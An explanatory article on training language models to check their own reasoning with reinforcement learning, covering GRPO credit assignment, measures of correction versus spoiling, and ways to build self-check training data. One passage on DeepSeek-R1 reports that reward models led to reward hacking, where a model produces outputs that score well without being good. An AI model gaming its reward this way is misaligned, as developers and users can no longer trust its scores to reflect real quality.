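# Training language models to check their own reasoning with reinforcement learning

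## Self-checks in reasoning models and how the models are trained

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. This reasoning often includes self-checks, passages in which the model goes back over something it has already written. It may redo a sum, substitute a solution into the original equation, or try a formula on a small case. Models learn to write self-checks through supervised fine-tuning, in which they imitate example texts, and reinforcement learning, in which they attempt problems and a grading program rewards the better attempts.

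Here is an invented example, far shorter than a real one. The question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5.

> There are 33 multiples of 3 up to 100, and 20 multiples of 5. 33 + 20 = 53, so the answer is 53.
>
> Wait, let me check that. 15 is a multiple of both, so I counted it twice, and the same goes for every multiple of 15. There are 6 of those. 53 − 6 = 47.
>
> Are there really 6? 15, 30, 45, 60, 75, 90. Yes.
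>
> Answer: 47

Everything above the last line is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. A trace is one complete output, made up of the chain of thought and the final answer. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. The same question can therefore produce a different trace on every run, and reinforcement learning depends on that variety.

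The first answer, meaning the first candidate answer to the whole problem in the trace, is 53. The wrong step is treating the sum as the count, which ignores the overlap. The second paragraph is a corrective check because it replaces a wrong result with a right one. The third is a confirmatory check because it leaves the earlier result unchanged. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, and confirmatory checks were far more common in the traces they studied.

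### Rechecks, changes of strategy and outside feedback

Suppose the model had written instead: "Counting overlaps is easy to get wrong. I'll count the numbers divisible by neither 3 nor 5 and subtract from 100." Here the model switches methods without examining the number 53. Long and colleagues call this a "rethink" and distinguish it from a "recheck", which tests an earlier result by recomputing it or trying it against the constraints of the problem. They had GPT-5 sort the reflective steps in traces from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on four sets of competition mathematics problems. Between 40 and 58 percent were rechecks. Counting every "wait" and "let me reconsider" as a self-check therefore combines two behaviors that are about equally common, although only a recheck can catch a specific mistake.

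How well a check works also depends on where its information comes from. A model that runs its program against tests gets new information, while one that only rereads the program must rely on the program itself and what it learned in training. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 with this difference in mind in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They found that correction worked well with reliable outside feedback, such as from a code interpreter or a proof assistant, a program that verifies formal proofs. Without such feedback, they found no convincing case of prompting alone getting a model to correct itself on general tasks. It did work on tasks that suit checking unusually well, such as those whose answers split into parts that the model can verify one by one. Large-scale fine-tuning also worked. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that the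 bottleneck is generating the feedback, that is, finding out what is wrong with an answer.

### From prompted review to reasoning models

Before reasoning models existed, the simple way to make a model check its answer was to ask it to. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this by prompting models to answer a question, review the answer for problems, and then answer again using the review. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school math word problems, GPT-4 scored 95.5 percent at first, 91.5 after one round of review and 89.0 after two. They gave GPT-4 only 200 of the questions, so the first drop amounts to eight questions and would not mean much by itself. But GPT-3.5, which they ran on the full test sets, also got worse. Its score fell from 75.9 to 74.7 on GSM8K after two rounds, and from 75.8 to 38.1 after one round on CommonSenseQA,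 a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Llama-2 fell from 62.0 to 36.5 on GSM8K. Rewording the review prompt reduced some of these losses but never produced a gain.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not tell which of their answers were right. GPT-3.5 kept its GSM8K answer about three-quarters of the time, and when it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake.

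Two earlier papers that reported improvements from much the same procedure had used the reference answers to decide when to stop. The model reviewed its first answer only if that answer was wrong, so review could never replace a correct first answer with a wrong one. Huang and colleagues also got an improvement under that rule, with GPT-4 rising to 97.5 percent on GSM8K, but someone who already has the reference answers doesn't need the model. Another reported gain, on writing text under set constraints, arose because the first prompt left out instructions that the review prompt included. When Huang and colleagues moved those instructions into the first prompt, the score fell from 81.8 before review to 75.1 after it.

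This result holds only partly for newer models. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested prompted review on such models and found that, pooled across models, it raised scores on every benchmark they tried. The gain was largest on Boolean satisfiability, where the task is to set variables to true or false so that a logical formula holds. Such a setting is hard to find but can be checked by substitution. Review removed about two thirds of the errors on this task, and it turned no more than 2.1 percent of all answers from right to wrong for any model. Review can still do harm where checking is harder. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75 percent of its answers but changed 13.25 percent from right to wrong. Stav and colleagues compared a reviewed answer only with a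 single unreviewed one, so some of the benefit may come from a second try. Gemini Pro, the strongest model in the set, gained little, and one reason they offer is that such a model may already correct itself while it reasons.

Reasoning models check their own work without a separate prompt. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) introduced o1, the model that made this approach widely known. OpenAI credited reinforcement learning with teaching o1 to recognize and correct its mistakes, and also to try a different approach when the current one fails. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics contest for high school students, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12 percent for the earlier GPT-4o. These scores don't show how much of the improvement came from checking. OpenAI also hid o1's raw chains of thought, which left outside researchers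 little to study. DeepSeek-AI, a Chinese developer, then released an open model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how self-checks appeared in that model during reinforcement learning, without any example texts to copy.

*Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes reasoning as a standard part of model releases by 2026. It is no longer optional on some leading models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists adaptive thinking as always on, and OpenAI's developer guide notes that GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests that set reasoning effort to "none".

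### Supervised fine-tuning and verifiable rewards

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example texts, here questions paired with good traces. For each token in a trace, training adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more probable given the question and the tokens before it. A model trained on traces full of self-checks will write self-checks in similar places and in similar words. But SFT trains the model to imitate every token, including mistakes that the trace later corrects. On the invented trace above, plain SFT would teach the model to write "so the answer is 53" as much as it would teach the correction.

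Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the example texts with grades. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name. Earlier reinforcement learning for language models mostly relied on a reward model, a second neural network that predicts how people would rate an output. *Tulu 3* put a simple verification function in its place, which pays a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and nothing otherwise. One round of training then goes like this:

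1. The model, in its current state, samples several traces for each question in a batch.
2. A program pulls the final answer out of each trace and grades it against the answer key, which holds reference answers for mathematics problems and test cases for programming problems.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters so that tokens from the better-graded traces become more probable and tokens from the worse-graded ones less so.

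Training data of this sort is on-policy, meaning that it was produced by the current version of the model being trained. The model therefore trains on its own mistakes, which may differ from those in someone else's examples. The answer key is outside feedback, but it is used only for grading. The model has no access to the key while writing a trace, so any self-check in that trace is unaided unless the model also has tools.

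An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. *DeepSeek-R1* used an outcome reward and an equally weighted format reward, which the model received for putting its reasoning between designated tags. Neither reward depended on what the reasoning said, so a correctly formatted trace with five careful checks scored the same as one with none if both ended in the right answer.

### How GRPO shares out the credit

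A grade of 0 or 1 says little until one knows how hard the question was. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), handles this by training another network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) proposed a cheaper method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does away with that network and compares each trace with other traces for the same question. Its central quantity is the advantage:

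A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the reward of the trace, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, which is all the traces sampled for one question. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, *DeepSeek-R1* used groups of 16, and *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used groups of 8.

Take a group of eight in which two traces are right (reward 1) and six are wrong (reward 0). The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The two right traces lie 0.75 above it and the six wrong ones 0.25 below, so the variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, and its square root gives s ≈ 0.433. Each right trace gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73. Each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The same arithmetic for other groups of eight gives:

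| Right traces out of 8 | Advantage of each right trace | Advantage of each wrong trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | (none) |

The rarer a success is among the eight traces, the larger the update it produces. If all eight traces are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes nothing. Chen and colleagues add a tiny constant to s to avoid dividing by zero in that case. Dividing by s also makes the advantages larger when nearly all the answers are right, or nearly all wrong, because s is then small. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers such questions in its discussion of the method's biases.

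For each token, the algorithm multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the token's probability under the current model to its probability under the version that sampled the trace. It clips this ratio to limit how far one batch can move the model, and subtracts a penalty if the model drifts from a fixed reference copy. *DeepSeekMath* points out that SFT and GRPO updates share the same form, in which a coefficient for each token determines how strongly its probability is pushed up or down. In SFT, this coefficient is the same positive number for every token of every example, while in GRPO it depends largely on the advantage and can be negative.

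Under an outcome reward, every token in a trace gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped. Suppose the trace about multiples of 3 and 5 is one of the two right ones in its group. Its corrective check, its confirmatory recount of the six multiples of 15, and the mistake that the corrective check fixed all get +1.73. If a check in one of the wrong traces caught an early mistake, but the model later made a different one, that check still gets −0.58.

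Training can distinguish useful checks from useless ones only by averaging over many traces. If traces with a certain kind of check end in right answers more often than traces without it, that check receives more positive advantage than negative and becomes more frequent. A check that makes no difference appears about equally often in right and wrong traces, so the updates that make it more and less likely roughly cancel. Training doesn't remove such a check, because an outcome reward doesn't penalize wasted tokens.

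*DeepSeekMath* also tried a finer-grained scheme, in which a separate model scores each reasoning step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onward. A good check could then receive credit even in a trace that ends in a wrong answer, but the scheme depends on the scoring model. DeepSeek-AI used no neural reward models when it trained *DeepSeek-R1* on reasoning tasks, because it had found that large-scale reinforcement learning with them led to reward hacking, where a model finds outputs that score well without being good.

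## Measuring whether self-checks help

Training with an outcome reward can raise a model's accuracy without improving its checks, because the model may solve more problems on the first try. To tell these effects apart, developers need to measure the accuracy of the first and final answers on the same problems, before and after training. If both accuracies rise by ten points, the model has become better at solving problems, but its checks add no more accuracy than before.

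The difference between first and final accuracy depends on how many wrong answers the review corrects and how many right answers it spoils, and very different combinations can produce the same difference. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows this with Huang and colleagues' test of GPT-4 on 200 GSM8K problems. GPT-4 got nine wrong at first and had eight fewer right answers after the review. It could have corrected none of the nine and spoiled eight right answers, or corrected all nine and spoiled 17. Telling these cases apart requires a record of whether each answer was right before and after the review.

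*AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models corrected wrong answers or abandoned right ones within a single reasoning trace. It gave 11 recent models 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the layout of text stand for a word or phrase, and compared the first answer in the visible reasoning with the final one. Every model's final answers were more accurate than its first ones, by between 0.6 and 11.4 percentage points. Qwen 3.8 Max rose from 50.0 to 58.4 percent by correcting 22.8 percent of its wrong first answers while changing 5.9 percent of its right ones to wrong. Gemini 3.5 Flash rose only from 42.2 to 42.8 percent, because it corrected just 4.0 percent of its wrong first answers and changed 4.1 percent of its right ones to wrong. These figures cover only traces in which both answers are visible. The ranking of the models also means little, because the recorded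 reasoning averaged about 105 characters per puzzle for GPT-5.6 Sol and 19,000 for Kimi K3.

### Why checking accuracy misleads

A self-check often ends in a verdict on the answer, and the share of accurate verdicts can be high even if the model never catches a mistake. If 90 percent of a model's answers are right and it labels every answer correct, its verdicts are 90 percent accurate. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) reports a real case from a test of Reflexion, a method in which a model judges its own answer and tries again if it judges the answer wrong. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, judged itself correct on every question, so it never tried again.

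Scoring right and wrong answers separately is more informative. Error recall is the share of wrong answers that the check flags as wrong, and the false alarm rate is the share of right answers that it flags as wrong. The precision of a "correct" verdict is the share of answers the check calls correct that are in fact right.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are right, and a checker has an error recall of 60 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent. It flags 60 of the 100 wrong answers and 90 of the 900 right ones. It therefore judges 870 answers correctly, fewer than the 900 for a checker that marks every answer correct. But 810 of the 850 answers it passes are right, so its precision is 95.3 percent, compared with 90 percent for the checker that passes everything. However, 90 of the 150 answers it flags are also right, and revising those 90 can only do harm.

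Models that check solutions can be biased toward accepting them or toward rejecting them. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), gpt-oss-120b accepted more than 95 percent of valid mathematical proofs but caught only 32 percent of invalid ones, under scoring that also compared its explanations with expert annotations. *VerifierBench* (2026) found the opposite bias in 19 models that wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. All 19 were worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones, and their programs accepted 21 to 70 percent of valid solutions.

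A checker can also reach high precision by accepting very few answers. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) therefore plots precision against coverage, the share of solutions the checker accepts. In the paper's experiments, Qwen3-8B wrote solutions and revised them using feedback from a checker. When the checker had no special training, the scores it gave rose from round to round while the solutions' accuracy stalled. A checker's own scores therefore can't replace grading against the answer key.

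### The net change in accuracy

Detecting an error is only half of a correction. In the puzzle traces, Doubao 2.1 Pro reached a better interpretation 1,084 times and failed to keep it 653 times, by Guo and colleagues' count. A formula for the effect of checking therefore needs separate rates for flagging an answer and for what happens next:

- a is the accuracy of the first answer.
- d is error recall, and u is the false alarm rate.
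- f is the repair rate, the share of flagged wrong answers that the model replaces with right ones.
- h is the spoiling rate, the share of flagged right answers that the model replaces with wrong ones.

Assume that the model keeps every answer it doesn't flag. Wrong first answers make up 1 − a of the total. The model flags a share d of them and repairs a share f of those, which adds (1 − a)·d·f to accuracy. Right first answers make up a of the total, and the model flags a share u and spoils a share h of those. Replacing one wrong answer with another changes nothing, so:

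net change = (1 − a)·d·f − a·u·h

The table below uses the hypothetical values d = 0.6, f = 0.4, u = 0.1 and h = 0.5. With these values, the checker corrects 24 percent of wrong answers and spoils 5 percent of right ones. The last column gives the false alarm rate at which checking would spoil as many answers as it corrects, if the other rates stayed the same.

| First-answer accuracy | Points gained | Points lost | Net change | Break-even false alarm rate |
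|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.0 | 2.5 | +9.5 | 48% |
| 80% | 4.8 | 4.0 | +0.8 | 12% |
| 90% | 2.4 | 4.5 | −2.1 | 5.3% |
| 95% | 1.2 | 4.8 | −3.6 | 2.5% |

The same checker helps the weaker models and harms the stronger ones, with break-even at an accuracy of a = 0.24 / 0.29 ≈ 0.83. A stronger model has fewer mistakes to fix and more right answers to spoil, so it needs a more precise checker. Reitich states that the share of wrong answers corrected must be more than a / (1 − a) times the share of right answers spoiled. Liu and Meng derived the same condition independently that year. The factor a / (1 − a) is 3 at 75 percent accuracy and 19 at 95 percent. At 95 percent, a model that spoils more than one in 19 of its right answers loses accuracy even if it corrects every mistake.

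*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains an earlier version of the formula, and its GSM8K results show the effect in real models. Llama3-8B corrected 44.9 percent of its wrong answers and changed 8.3 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 71.0 to 78.1 percent. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 23.9 percent of its wrong answers and changed only 3.2 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy fell from 93.6 to 92.1 percent because it had so few mistakes to fix. With GPT-4 Turbo's rates and Llama3-8B's starting accuracy, the formula gives a gain of 4.7 points.

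Repeating the check doesn't avoid this problem. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) models repeated rounds in which the model receives only its latest answer and the two rates stay constant. Accuracy on a question then converges to the correction rate divided by the sum of the correction and spoiling rates. If every question had the illustrative rates above, that limit would be 0.83, the break-even point, and a model that began at 0.9 would fall toward it.

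All these rates should come from the same run. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 detected 81.5 percent of its errors and corrected 26.8 percent, while a Claude model detected 10.1 percent and corrected 29.1 percent. The Claude model must have corrected errors it hadn't flagged, so its detection rate doesn't show what it did when revising. The most accurate model, a DeepSeek model with 94 percent accuracy, corrected the smallest share of its errors, 16.7 percent. Its errors may have been harder. If so, the table above is too favorable to strong models.

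### Controls for a fair comparison

A model that ignores its first answer and solves the problem again will turn some wrong answers into right ones. If it solves a given problem 70 percent of the time, then 0.3 × 0.7 = 21 percent of pairs of attempts go from wrong to right, and another 21 percent go from right to wrong. Average accuracy stays the same, but counting only the corrections would suggest a large benefit. A self-check therefore has to do better than independent resampling.

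Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, tested whether models really correct their mistakes by asking eight of them to write trick questions under explicit rules, reflect on the ones that failed and try again. The share of valid questions rose from 23 to 44 percent. But about 85 percent of the failed retries failed in the same way as before, and Weatherhead and colleagues attribute the gains largely to chance. The models also retried only failed items, the same advantage that Huang and colleagues found in earlier work.

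Checks use tokens that could instead go to more attempts, with a majority vote to choose the answer. Mirzaei compared seven prompting methods with majority voting on 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks. Using 16 attempts per question, Mirzaei calculated how accurate voting is at each token budget, then compared each method with voting at the number of tokens that method used. None of the 36 comparisons showed a reliable gain over voting. In all 18 that involved a model inspecting its own output, the method scored below voting, ten times reliably so before a correction for all 36 comparisons. When a model with 1.5 billion parameters picked the best of its own eight attempts, a majority vote over the same eight did better by 8.0 and 11.3 points on the two benchmarks. At 7 billion parameters the difference was 2.0 and 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. These were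 small models following prompts, so the results are weak evidence about models trained to check themselves.

Refinement can also do better than voting. In *CoRefine* (2026), refinement guided by the model's confidence matched a 20-sample vote on the 2025 AIME with 77 percent fewer tokens. On HMMT 2025, it scored 11.7 points higher with nearly the same compute.

Comparing a verifier with repeated solution attempts at equal token use requires deciding whether to count input tokens. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) reports that a verifier used an average of 44,761 output tokens and 71,628 input tokens per problem, compared with 5,284 and 795 for one solution attempt. The verifier used as many tokens as about 8 attempts if only output is counted, and about 19 if input is counted too.

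A stricter test is whether further reasoning can improve on the majority vote. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took a vote over 16 responses from each of three open reasoning models on 150 contest problems. They then generated eight more responses and overrode the vote only if enough of the eight agreed on a different answer. More reasoning from the same model rarely changed the vote, and never did when seven had to agree. Programs that the model wrote and the researchers ran did better. With a threshold of six, they corrected 2.6 votes per 100 and overturned no correct ones. When a second, stronger model supplied the extra responses, Ma and Zhang found no clear advantage over using that model alone, so tests of a stronger model as a checker should include the same comparison.

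Running each problem only once also makes the measured rates unreliable. Error recall is calculated only from wrong answers, and GPT-4 gave just nine in 200 questions. Wu and Raghunathan ran each test problem 32 times, which helps but doesn't replace testing on more problems. To keep near-copies of training problems out of the test set, they converted every problem into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and dropped test problems whose embeddings were too close to that of a training problem.

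Rates that hold on new problems may still not carry over to a different mix of difficulty levels. Reitich estimated them for a model solving arithmetic problems of five difficulty levels after seeing another model's solution. The estimates predicted accuracy on new problems with an average error of 0.8 points when the mix stayed the same, but 7.1 points when all the test problems came from a single level. Stav and colleagues also found that prompted review tended to help more on the BBEH subtasks that two language models rated as more checkable, with a rank correlation of 0.65.

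### Using another model to label checks

Long traces are slow to read, so researchers usually use a second model to find the checks and first answers. Its reliability depends on the task. Comparing a final answer with a reference is easy. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) used three models from different developers to do this on 238 samples, and all three gave the same result on 95.0 percent.

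Identifying which passage contains a real revision is harder than judging whether a trace contains one. Guo and colleagues had Qwen 3.8 Max and GPT-5.5 label 50 traces. The two models agreed 87 percent of the time on whether a trace contained a useful revision. Their agreement on individual revision events was lower, with an F1 score of 76.7 percent, a measure that accounts for both missed and spurious events. Guo and colleagues also tested labeling rules against 62 revisions that people had confirmed. Rules that tracked the answer, the evidence and the fit between them scored 80.3 percent, while searching for reflective phrases scored 65.3 percent.

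Some of the labels need human review, because models that agree with each other may be making the same mistakes. In the trick-question study, Weatherhead and colleagues measured agreement between model and human labels at a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two human raters had reached only 0.55 with each other before discussing their differences, which suggests that the labeling rules left room for disagreement.

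### Benchmarks of self-correction and verification

A model that leaves an error uncorrected may be unable to recognize it, or may not be checking for it. Tsui separates these possibilities by planting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. The "blind spot" is the relative drop in accuracy when the error is in the reply instead of the message. It averaged 64.5 percent across 14 models without reasoning training, and was small or negative for reasoning models. Because the drop is relative, a small blind spot doesn't mean that a model corrects many errors. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had a blind spot of 0.5 percent on the hardest set, but reached the right answer 49 percent of the time in either condition.

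Planted errors may differ from those a model makes itself. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as a user's errors. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) describes a related benchmark that starts an open reasoning model's chain of thought with a wrong first step. Most models lost 3.7 to 11.4 points of accuracy, while Qwen3-235B-A22B lost none.

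Other benchmarks compare solving with verifying. *Hard2Verify* (2025) covers difficult open-ended mathematics, with human labels for every solution step. Three models judged the steps of their own solutions, and the share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had gotten right. A checker that approves every step would score exactly the share of steps that are right, so this result shows only that the models did better than blanket approval. Error recall and the false alarm rate would show how much better.

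## Producing training examples that contain self-checks

Before building training data, developers have to decide whether the model needs examples of self-checks. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that already appears in some of the model's traces. If self-checks hardly ever appear, the model has to learn them before reinforcement learning, either from examples or during pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of ordinary text.

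### Reinforcement learning without examples

DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, without examples of self-checking. It applied GRPO to a base model, which had only been pretrained, with rewards for accuracy and format. The prompt asked for reasoning followed by an answer and didn't mention checking. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that ten "reflective" words, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek-AI called this an "aha moment", a phrase the model had used when it stopped partway through some algebra and started again.

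Other researchers soon disputed that reinforcement learning had created the behavior. *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested several base models, which had received no reinforcement learning, on 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Most of the models already wrote phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again". Qwen2.5 models did so most often, and most open attempts to reproduce R1-Zero had started from them. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much the same group, found the same behavior in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, including a response that contained the word "Aha!"

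The base model may have picked up self-checking from other AI systems. DeepSeek-AI says it did not deliberately add synthetic text, but some web pages in the pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI models.

Models without reasoning training can also act on such checks. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had each of seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution, used another model to insert an error there, and let the first model continue as if the error were its own. On GSM8K, Llama 3.3 70B still reached the right answer 43.1 percent of the time, compared with 96.4 percent without the error. With the error, the much smaller Command R7B was right 10.8 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 89.3 percent. Silver and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies an existing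 ability, but concede that the inserted errors may be easier to notice than natural ones.

DeepSeek-AI's word counts don't show how much amplification took place. The list includes "but" and "however", which have many other uses. The traces also became much longer. In the follow-up paper, R1-Zero's correct responses to MATH questions were eight times as long as the base model's, so the reflective words may not have become more common relative to length. The spike in "wait" also came at about the time DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum trace length, at step 8,200.

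Length is a poor sign of reflection. GRPO, as commonly implemented, divides each trace's contribution to the loss by the trace's length, so a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Liu and colleagues argue that this bias makes wrong answers longer during training, whether or not the extra text contains useful checks.

They also tested whether R1-Zero's responses were more accurate when they contained reflection. They sampled 100 responses to each question and compared those with reflection to those without. On nearly half the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. Comparing responses to the same question gives better evidence than comparing across questions, where hard problems would produce both more reflection and more mistakes. But R1-Zero may reflect more on attempts that are already going badly, in which case the comparison understates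 the value of its checks.

Another objection is theoretical. *Beyond Markovian* argues that conventional reinforcement learning gives a model no built-in incentive to reflect, because the best next step depends only on the current state of the problem and not on how the model got there. On this view, it is unclear whether reflection will emerge in a given training run. The experiments partly support this, since the result depends heavily on the starting model.

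### Priming a model before reinforcement learning

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) compared two base models of the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which players use arithmetic on given numbers to reach a target. The models began with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of identical reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60 percent of the problems and Llama about 30 percent.

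The researchers had GPT-4o-mini count four behaviors in the traces: verification, backtracking (dropping an approach that has failed), setting subgoals, and working backward from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before training began. To test whether this caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues "primed" the models with a short round of SFT before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the examples under instructions to use only certain behaviors. Each data set had 1,000 examples. Five sets contained backtracking, alone or with other behaviors, and two were controls, one with an empty chain of thought and the other with a chain of thought filled with placeholder tokens.

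Priming with examples of backtracking let Llama match or exceed Qwen's performance. With the control examples, Llama stayed at about 30 to 35 percent, so extra tokens alone didn't help. The empty examples hurt Qwen, which stopped exploring the useful behaviors. When the examples contained all four behaviors, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two.

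Gandhi and colleagues then primed Llama only with examples that ended in wrong solutions, and it did as well as it had with the regular examples. A likely reason is that a model can still learn from a failed Countdown trace how to compare a result with the target and try something else. The outcome reward can then distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Because these examples all came from one game, the researchers also tried changing the pretraining text. They selected mathematical web documents that contained the four behaviors and had Qwen-2.5-32B rewrite them as questions with thoughts and answers. They also made a control set, which was rewritten the same way but contained few of the behaviors. Each set had 8.3 million tokens. After further pretraining on the first set, Llama improved about as much as Qwen under reinforcement learning. Llama pretrained on the control set made limited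 progress.

This is strong evidence that the starting behaviors matter on Countdown, but checking is unusually easy there because the model only has to compare a number with the target. On real mathematics, subject knowledge also limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. In Liu and colleagues' tests on five mathematics benchmarks, reinforcement learning raised the average score of plain Llama-3.2-3B from 3.3 to 6.8 percent. When the model was first pretrained further on mathematical questions and answers, reinforcement learning raised its score from 0.1 to 20.7 percent.

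### Copying traces from a stronger model

The simplest way to get examples is distillation, which means sampling traces from a stronger model for SFT. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, which raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 16.7 to 56.7 percent. LoRA, which updates only a small share of the parameters, also worked well.

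The problems alone can't explain the improvement. In a smaller experiment with 4,600 examples, training on traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, raised the MATH-500 score from 84.8 to 89.2 percent, while training on short, plain solutions lowered it to 70.4. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the self-checks, because the QwQ traces were also much longer and came from a different source.

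Distillation is a cheap way to produce training examples. DeepSeek-AI says it spent $10,000 to create about 800,000 SFT examples, sampled mostly from its own models. That is a little over one cent per example, and training R1-Zero cost $202,000 by comparison. *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024), part of an attempt to reproduce OpenAI's o1, also describes distillation as a cost-effective and reliable way to collect long reasoning traces. But distillation requires a stronger model whose chains of thought are visible, and o1's were hidden.

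The student also copies the teacher's habits. After training on the QwQ traces, Li and colleagues' model wrote an average of 15,902 tokens per AIME problem, up from 825, and used 261 reflective keywords per response. The student's checks may also depend on the style of the surrounding text. In Silver and colleagues' GSM8K test, QwQ recovered from a planted error 66.4 percent of the time after an opening it had written itself, but 24.0 percent of the time after an opening written by another model. DeepSeek-R1 recovered about equally often after either kind of opening.

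Some student models gain little. Llama-3.1-8B improved only slightly on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. Before training, it had solved fewer than 10 percent of them even with eight attempts per problem. Fine-tuning on R1's traces lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's score on MGSM, a set of grade-school math problems in several languages, from 42.3 to 33.7 percent.

### Turning a search into one text

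Developers without a suitable teacher can run a search algorithm and write down everything it tries, including the dead ends. Here is an invented example for a Countdown problem with the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target 32:

> 25 + 3 = 28. Left: 28, 30, 4.
>
> 28 + 4 = 32. Left: 32, 30. No combination of these gives 32.
>
> Back to 25, 30, 3, 4.
>
> 30 − 25 = 5. Left: 5, 3, 4.
>
> 5 + 3 = 8. Left: 8, 4.
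>
> 8 × 4 = 32. Target reached.

A clean solution would keep only the last three lines. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, compared the two kinds of text by training 250-million-parameter models from scratch. They generated 500,000 searches with 12 simple strategies, and only about 57 percent of the searches reached the target. A model trained on these searches solved 51.27 percent of new problems, while a model trained on 500,000 clean solutions, all correct, solved 25.73 percent.

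For a number game, an ordinary program can produce such searches at almost no cost. In mathematics, a language model has to propose the steps, and the algorithm must sample many continuations to find out which ones lead anywhere. A search tree also doesn't contain any explanation of why a branch failed. *O1 Replication Journey* (2024) proposed "journey learning", which trains a model on the whole path to a solution, mistakes included. The project's second report describes the procedure:

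1. A tree search explores different solution paths.
2. The researchers select a route through the tree that includes wrong turns but ends in the right answer.
3. A language model examines the earlier steps, identifies the errors and writes the missing reflections.
4. The resulting text serves as an SFT example.

*ASTRO* (2025) applies supervised fine-tuning to data from Monte Carlo tree search, which draws more of its samples from promising branches. Reinforcement learning follows the fine-tuning.

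The main advantage of these methods is that the examples contain real dead ends, which show the model what a failed path looks like and where to resume. The developer can also control how many dead ends the examples contain. The drawback is that the model also learns to imitate the way the algorithm searches. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) found that, on Countdown and Sudoku, this tied the model to a particular search strategy and made it write too much. Models that had learned to backtrack did not always outperform models that made several separate attempts. Reinforcement learning helped the backtracking models find more efficient strategies, so a crude search may still be a good starting point.

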